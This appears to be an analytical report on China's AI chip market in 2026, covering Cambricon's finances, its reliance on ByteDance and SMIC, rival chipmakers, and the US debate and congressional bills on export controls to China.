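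Cambricon's revenue rose 108% to 6 billion yuan ($890 million) in the first half of 2026, and its net profit rose 123% to 2.31 billion yuan. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 55%, according to *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026). In the first nine months, revenue rose 107% to 9.53 billion yuan and net profit rose 131% to 3.71 billion yuan, according to Cambricon's (寒武纪) own third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

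| 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Net profit | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.89 billion yuan | +160% | 1.01 billion yuan | +185% |
| Second quarter | 3.11 billion yuan | +76% | 1.30 billion yuan | +90% |
| Third quarter | 3.53 billion yuan | +104% | 1.40 billion yuan | +148% |

Year-on-year comparisons make Cambricon's current growth look faster than it is. Revenue rose by about half between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but by only 22% over the next two quarters. *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), a report on the results in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, describes quarter-to-quarter growth as slowing. Profit growth did slow, from 28% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, but revenue growth rose from 8% to 13.5%.

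If Cambricon's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue, it will take in about 13 billion yuan this year, or nearly $2 billion. That is double its 2025 revenue, an increase of about $1 billion. Huawei's expected increase is $4.5 billion.

#### A few large customers

Five customers provided 94% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and one of them provided roughly 80%. Peddie notes that Chinese media identify the largest customer as ByteDance, which reportedly ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips in advance. That is well above the 116,000 chips that IDC counted for Cambricon in all of 2025. Cambricon hasn't disclosed whether it has since become less dependent on its largest customer.

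If ByteDance still accounts for 80% of Cambricon's revenue, moving a quarter of its purchases elsewhere would cut Cambricon's sales by a fifth. ByteDance is designing its own chips, as Huawei did before it stopped using Cambricon's. The shortage of accelerators protects Cambricon for now, because a company that can't get enough of them has little reason to drop a supplier.

Cambricon's accounts suggest that it carries much of the risk itself. At the end of September it had prepaid suppliers 3.04 billion yuan, while its customers had prepaid it only 141 million yuan. Its operations generated 228 million yuan of cash in the first nine months of the year, far less than its profit, because it spent so much on inventory.

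#### Why growth depends on foundry capacity

Cambricon relies on SMIC's advanced production lines and competes with Huawei and more than a dozen other designers for capacity there. Peddie reports yields of around 20% on those lines, so Cambricon can sell more chips only if SMIC allocates it more wafers or if a larger share of the dies work. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Cambricon earns no revenue from a ByteDance order until it has the parts to fill it, so analysts such as Li treat supply as the key to its growth.

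Cambricon's inventory grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September. China Securities Journal interprets this growth and the advance payments as an effort to lock in suppliers' capacity. At a gross margin of 55%, goods that cost 11.7 billion yuan would sell for about 26 billion, almost two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The inventory is the best evidence that sales could soon jump, but the accounts don't show how much of it is finished chips, and processor dies are of little use without memory.

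In a statement after the results, Cambricon repeated its target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue over the three years from 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). With about 13 billion yuan this year, it would have to average more than 43 billion in each of the next two, over three times as much, which better demand alone couldn't produce.

Cambricon also spends little on research compared with Huawei. It spent about 700 million yuan in the first half of 2026, less than the much smaller Moore Threads. Huawei spent 121.4 billion yuan, though that covers everything from phones to telecoms networks. Cambricon's low research spending helps explain its high profit, but could make it harder for the company to keep up with Huawei's yearly launches.

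### What it would take for Cambricon to come second

Cambricon aims to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, which would put it far ahead of T-Head. It will almost certainly miss that target, since IDC counted only 100,000 in the first half. Cambricon's revenue for that half works out to about 60,000 yuan ($8,900) per chip, close to the 56,000 yuan for 2025, which suggests that IDC's count is roughly right.

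If its chips sold for 60,000 yuan each, Cambricon shipped about 59,000 in the third quarter and about 160,000 in the first nine months. It would have to ship another 340,000 in the fourth quarter to reach its target. Those chips would bring in more than 20 billion yuan, nearly six times its third-quarter revenue.

Cambricon would need far fewer chips to pass T-Head for the year. If T-Head ships another 140,000 in the second half, Cambricon has to ship more than 180,000 in the same period, including about 121,000 in the fourth quarter, twice its third-quarter number. Its inventory makes that increase conceivable, but it hasn't managed anything close to it this year. Cambricon could more easily come second for the second half alone, which would take about 81,000 chips in the fourth quarter.

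The ranking of Chinese chipmakers in 2027 will depend largely on how SMIC divides its capacity, whether ByteDance keeps buying from Cambricon while it introduces its own chips, and whether Alibaba lets T-Head keep growing as slowly as it did in early 2026. Continued slow growth at T-Head already looks doubtful, because Alibaba plans to spend more on it.

Cambricon is more likely than Hygon to rank second among independent suppliers by accelerator revenue. Hygon's total revenue was larger, at about 9.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but that includes sales of general-purpose server processors. If its roughly 60,000 accelerators sold at the same average price as Cambricon's, they brought in about 3.6 billion yuan, compared with Cambricon's 6 billion.

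### Why customers design their own chips

Internet companies that develop their own chips can avoid paying another chipmaker's profit, as well as save electricity and depend less on American suppliers. At a gross margin of 55%, a 60,000-yuan Cambricon chip sells for about 33,000 yuan more than its direct cost. A customer that buys 100,000 of them a year therefore pays 3.3 billion yuan above direct cost, about twice Cambricon's yearly research spending. An in-house programme with a similar research budget would pay for itself at about 50,000 chips a year, if it worked and the chips cost the same to make.

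A company that designs its own AI chip has to pay engineers and write software for it, and the chip may arrive late or perform badly. ByteDance and Alibaba use enough accelerators to take that risk.

AI model developers are also doing more of their own chip design, though most are much smaller than the internet companies and would find it harder to recover the cost. *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) attributes this to rising demand for inference, restricted access to Nvidia's chips, and the limits of Huawei's production and software. A developer can also tailor a chip to its own models. But designing chips in-house doesn't solve the production problem, because they have to compete with Huawei's and Cambricon's chips for the same wafers and memory.

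So far, in-house chips have taken little market share from the two named winners. The in-house share of domestic supply falls slightly, from 30% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to TrendForce's June figures, which Deng reported. In-house chips and those of independent Chinese suppliers have both grown mainly by taking market share from foreign suppliers.

T-Head and Kunlunxin still have a large effect on Cambricon relative to its size. Together they shipped about 220,000 chips in the first half, more than twice as many as Cambricon. If their owners had bought even half of those chips from Cambricon instead, its shipments would have more than doubled, provided it could have had that many made.

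#### Where the 2027 budgets are going

Competition from in-house chips may increase next year. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story from 2 December based on four unnamed people. Each has a supplier of its own to favour:

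- Tencent may spend more on Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Huawei should remain its largest domestic supplier.
- Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head.
- ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and to go on buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of that budget to Chinese chips. Half of the minimum, 15 billion yuan, would be more than Cambricon's likely revenue for 2026. Huawei can expect a share of the spending from both Tencent and ByteDance. Cambricon appears only in ByteDance's plans, so it would remain as dependent on one customer as before. Peddie expects Alibaba to become a significant buyer too, but Alibaba's preference for T-Head makes that less certain.

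The companies haven't decided how much spending to move to domestic suppliers, which may not be able to make enough chips for them. People familiar with the plans also expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, so some of the money may go unspent.

New US rules increase competition for factory capacity. AsiaOne reports that TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is generally steering these designers towards much older processes. Companies that lose access to TSMC will presumably turn to SMIC. Cambricon already depends on SMIC, so it would face more rivals for the same wafers. Huawei is better placed because it is a larger customer and is building its own factories.

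### The smaller listed companies

Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren mainly sell GPUs, while Hygon sells both accelerators and ordinary server processors. The results below come from company announcements. 中国证券报 reports the figures for Hygon and MetaX, and Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports those for Moore Threads. The Biren figures are less certain because they come secondhand from Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026).

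| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | January to September | 14.96 billion yuan | +58% | profit of 2.85 billion yuan |
| MetaX (company forecast) | January to September | 2.54 to 3.11 billion yuan | +106% to +151% | profit of 587 to 717 million yuan |
| Moore Threads | January to June | 1.74 billion yuan | +147% | loss, 96% smaller than a year earlier |
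| Biren | January to June | $184 million (about 1.2 billion yuan) | nearly +2,000% | not given |

Biren's growth rate is about 18 times Cambricon's, but its revenue started from less than $10 million. Biren added about $175 million of revenue in the first half, while Cambricon added about $460 million. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren together had about 4.3 billion yuan of revenue in that period, about 70% of Cambricon's.

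Most of MetaX's second-quarter profit probably came from a one-off gain. Its forecasts for the first nine months and the third quarter imply that it earned about 612 million yuan in the first half. Peddie reports a loss of 99 million yuan in the first quarter, so MetaX must have made about 711 million yuan in the second, on revenue of only about 762 million. Selling chips could hardly produce a profit that large. For the third quarter, MetaX forecasts a result between a loss of 25 million yuan and a profit of 105 million.

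## What the shift says about US export controls

Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market has become evidence in a dispute in Washington over whether American companies should sell AI chips to China at all. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued before the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026 that they should, within limits. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

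The two sides disagree about why Nvidia lost the market, and also about how much the loss matters.

### The case against the controls

Huang and other critics of the controls argue roughly as follows:

1. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market, so Chinese companies built their AI on American chips and software.
2. The controls took Nvidia's better chips off sale, and buyers turned to Huawei.
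3. Huawei can spend the revenue on research, and developers who use its chips write software for them instead of for Nvidia's.
4. With better chips and software, Huawei can compete with American companies in the rest of the world.

Huang called export control "a failure" in May 2025 (Dyos 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*) and said a year later that it had "largely backfired" (Malik 2026, *NVDA Stock Gains In Premarket*). But he doesn't want to abolish the controls entirely. In his written testimony to the Senate, he accepts that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

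Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion is the size of China's whole AI market, which he complained in 2025 was "effectively closed to US industry", according to the Associated Press story *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (AsiaOne, 2026). It is a plausible estimate of demand, since it lies between Bernstein's figures for 2025 and 2027. But Bernstein expects all Chinese companies, including Huawei, to sell only $19 billion of chips this year. Buyers can't spend much of the rest because nobody delivers the chips.

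Huang gave the 95% figure in an interview quoted by ABC News, but did not specify a date or unit. If the figure is comparable to Bernstein's estimates, Nvidia's share fell by 29 percentage points up to 2024, while the company could still sell weakened chips, and will fall by another 58 points by the end of 2026. Two-thirds of the loss would then fall within the past two years, when both governments were restricting sales.

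The claim about research is weak for Huawei. Its AI chip revenue should rise by $4.5 billion this year, which would cover only an eighth of its annual research spending of about $36 billion, even if all of it went to research. Cambricon fits the argument better because it became profitable in the year of the H20 restriction, but it still spends little on research.

Huang also said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. For now, the shortage in China has forced Huawei to limit supplies abroad, so it is a more serious competitor for the end of the decade than for today. The critics have a stronger argument about software, because developers who have adapted their models to Ascend chips may not switch back.

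### The case for the controls

Defenders start from Beijing's intentions instead of Nvidia's sales:

1. Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls, and would have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Chinese companies could take over.
2. Until then, Nvidia's sales would have given China computing power that its own factories couldn't produce.
3. Chinese AI developers are short of computing power above all, so those sales would have helped them catch up with American ones.
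4. Controls on chipmaking tools and HBM keep Chinese factories from closing the gap themselves.

Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made this case to a House committee in January. Pottinger (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that the Chinese government has put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014. That effort began eight years before the first US controls on AI chips. He quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China imports technology "to catch up better". On the shortage, he cites Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, who called production capacity the main bottleneck.

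David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable US controls (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He chose industries in which China succeeded, so the list doesn't show how often Chinese industrial policy fails. But it does show that Beijing doesn't need an American ban to build up an industry.

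Feith also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is higher but supports the same conclusion.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January, AsiaOne reports. He thinks China will develop its own industry anyway and that sales would only help it in the meantime. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips.

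Not every supporter of controls argues for restricting both chipmaking equipment and finished chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American lead. That doesn't commit him to opposing sales of the H200, since a government can withhold the equipment and still sell finished chips.

The controls on chipmaking machines are also less complete than the argument implies. Feith considers the EUV ban the clearest success, but says China still buys enormous volumes of other equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch companies. The scarcity of Chinese HBM is better evidence that the controls limit output.

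### Why a 90% share suits both sides

Huang judges success by American chip sales in China, so to him a market supplied 90% by Chinese chips is close to total defeat. Feith rejects market share in China as the test. He argues that selling as many chips there as possible could weaken the United States by helping Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services to sell in other countries.

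The two measures would move in opposite directions if Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. The domestic share of the high-end market would fall from 90% to about 72%, based on DigiTimes's forecast. China's yearly supply of computing power would rise by about 40%, assuming that the Chinese chips are as fast as Huawei's average and the foreign ones as fast as an H100. Huang could call this outcome a recovery, but Pottinger would call it a serious mistake.

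Export controls would also raise the domestic share if they worked exactly as their defenders intend, because fewer foreign chips would reach China. Defenders and critics should therefore both expect a 90% share, so reaching it can't settle which side is right.

### What happened after each change in the rules

The order of events is better evidence of whether the controls drove buyers to Huawei. If they did, purchases should have shifted toward Huawei after each tightening and back after each loosening.

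| Change in US policy | What Chinese buyers did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023: tighter | mostly kept buying Nvidia's weakened chips | continued to subsidise domestic chips |
| April 2025: tighter (H20) | bought somewhat more from Chinese companies and left much of their demand unmet | continued to promote domestic chips |
| July 2025: looser (H20) | bought about $50 million of licensed H20s by November | discouraged purchases |
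| December 2025: looser (H200) | sought the chips, and about ten companies got US clearance | let only tens of thousands into the mainland |
| November 2026: tighter (renting abroad) | Moonshot cancelled a deal in Indonesia | was still withholding most H200s |

The first controls didn't drive buyers away from Nvidia, which still made 66% of sales in 2024 by Bernstein's estimate. Companies kept buying its chips even in slower versions, which weakens the critics' case that controls in general caused the shift. But foreign suppliers still had most of the market after ten years of Chinese subsidies, which also weakens the defenders' case that Beijing's ambition alone explains it.

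The H20 restriction had a clearer effect, though most of the lost business didn't go to Chinese companies. Bernstein estimated in July 2025 that Chinese vendors gained only nine cents for every dollar of sales the restriction cost Nvidia. Bernstein's later figures imply that Chinese vendors gain a little over 40 cents in 2026 for every dollar that foreign suppliers lose.

Neither loosening brought the buyers back. Chinese companies' large orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards suggest that they still wanted its products. Two weeks after the rule on renting abroad and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments, news broke that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, as the critics would predict. But Beijing had also been withholding the chips for most of the year, and that alone could explain the move.

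### What Beijing's refusal of the H200 implies

American controls are probably not the only thing keeping Nvidia out of China, since the licences of 2026 should otherwise have restored at least some of its business. Huang has described Nvidia as "banned on both sides", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms*. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：国家安全高于出口！英伟达不为走私芯片提供支持* (2026) reports that he told shareholders in June he didn't know whether China would allow the H200 in.

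Critics of the controls can reply that US policy changed the Chinese government's mind about American chips. After the US government cut off the H20 and reversed itself within three months, Chinese officials could no longer count on American supply. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the case for lifting the controls now. If the controls destroyed China's trust in American suppliers, lifting them won't quickly restore it, and the United States would give up its restrictions for a market that may stay closed.

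Beijing's behaviour also weakens a simple version of the defenders' case. Pottinger warned in January that the H200 would speed up China's military modernisation and help its AI companies compete. Beijing then turned most of the chips away, so China's own government was mainly responsible for keeping the H200 from Chinese developers in 2026. The roughly 110,000 H200s that Nvidia sold under licence have about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year, so Washington's decision strengthened China much less than Pottinger feared.

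To explain why a country so short of computing power would refuse it, Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwell chips. Chinese companies may also have already had access to better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad. He cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power.

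The effect of American licences for the H200 depends on why Beijing has resisted the chip. If its aim is to protect Huawei, the licences make little difference. If Chinese companies could do without the H200 because they were renting Blackwells in Malaysia, the November rule should make Beijing more willing to accept the H200. A release of the Hong Kong stock in 2027 would be evidence for the second explanation.

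The smuggling contradicts another of Huang's claims. He said in May that China had "all the chips they need" and therefore didn't need Nvidia's, Fox Business reports. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded at the Senate hearing that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into the country. Buyers wouldn't pay smugglers' prices for something they had enough of. Huang's claim is more plausible for the Chinese armed forces, which could probably meet their needs from a small part of Huawei's output.

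#### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China's AI chip market would have developed since 2022 without the controls, and several often-cited pieces of evidence fit either position. Huawei's growth could come from the loss of a competitor or from years of state support. In December 2025 Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion more for the chip industry. Pottinger sees this as a sign of desperation about a growing gap, but a critic could say the controls provoked it.

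Feith takes Chinese complaints about the chip shortage as proof that the controls are working. The complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt now, but they don't show whether Chinese industry will end up stronger, because companies would complain during a painful shortage in either case.

The dates of the subsidies show that Beijing's effort began in 2014, before the controls, but not how fast it would have progressed without them. ABC News reports that Chinese chipmakers have rushed to become self-sufficient since 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips. If the effort was already under way and sped up after 2019, that would support part of each argument.

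Before the H20 restriction, Bernstein forecast that Chinese companies would get 37% of spending in 2025. After the ban and its partial reversal, it forecast 43%. These forecasts are the closest thing to a comparison of the market with and without the restriction. They suggest that the Chinese share was already large and that the restriction added about six percentage points in its first year. But earlier controls had already limited Nvidia to weakened chips, so the 37% doesn't show what the Chinese share would have been without any export controls.

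The record suggests that American rules did much to determine when Nvidia lost its Chinese customers, and that Beijing's decisions are the main reason it hasn't won them back. Critics are therefore probably right that the controls sped up Nvidia's replacement. But defenders are probably also right that repealing them now would add more to China's computing power than to lasting American influence there, if Beijing let the chips in at all.

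### The bills before Congress

Congress is moving towards the defenders' position. Fortune (2025) reported that its members have generally regarded sales of high-end AI chips to China as a security risk. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China, has increased the pressure. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Huang told legislators it had not diverted chips, to the best of his knowledge.

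Feith describes four bills that bear directly on China's supply of AI chips:

| Bill | What it would do | Premise it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | put limits on exports of the most capable chips into law, make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences, and speed up exports to allies | Nvidia's chips would give China computing power it can't make |
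| Chip Security Act | require chipmakers to add technical measures that detect and prevent diversion | smuggled chips give China the same advantage as legal ones |
| Remote Access Security Act | extend export-control law to computing power that companies rent over the internet | China benefits from chips that never cross its border |
| MATCH Act | press Japan and the Netherlands to match US controls on chipmaking tools, and use American legal powers over foreign products if they don't | controls on tools hold down Chinese output |

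None of the four is based on Huang's view of the Chinese market. The AI OVERWATCH Act's provision for faster exports to allies does fit his principle that the world's AI should run on American technology. The defenders share that principle for every market except China and other adversaries.

The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators often attach measures that might not pass alone. In July, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing denounced it and two other export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had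 passed its own version, while the Senate's had been through only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip measures. Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, similarly argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

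Scott first signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the final package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Bloomberg expected them to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, and The Washington Sun reported that legislators were also seeking Trump's approval.

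According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to license Blackwells for China. It would mainly prevent another reversal like those on the H20 and H200. As Faisal describes it, the ban applies to chips a generation ahead of the H200, so it wouldn't by itself end H200 licensing.

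The ban would make foreign chipmakers less likely to recover in China, since Nvidia could offer nothing newer than the H200 through at least mid-2028. The MATCH Act could matter more for China's total supply. If it worked, Chinese factories would make fewer chips than they otherwise would, but the domestic share could stay near 90% as long as few foreign chips came in.
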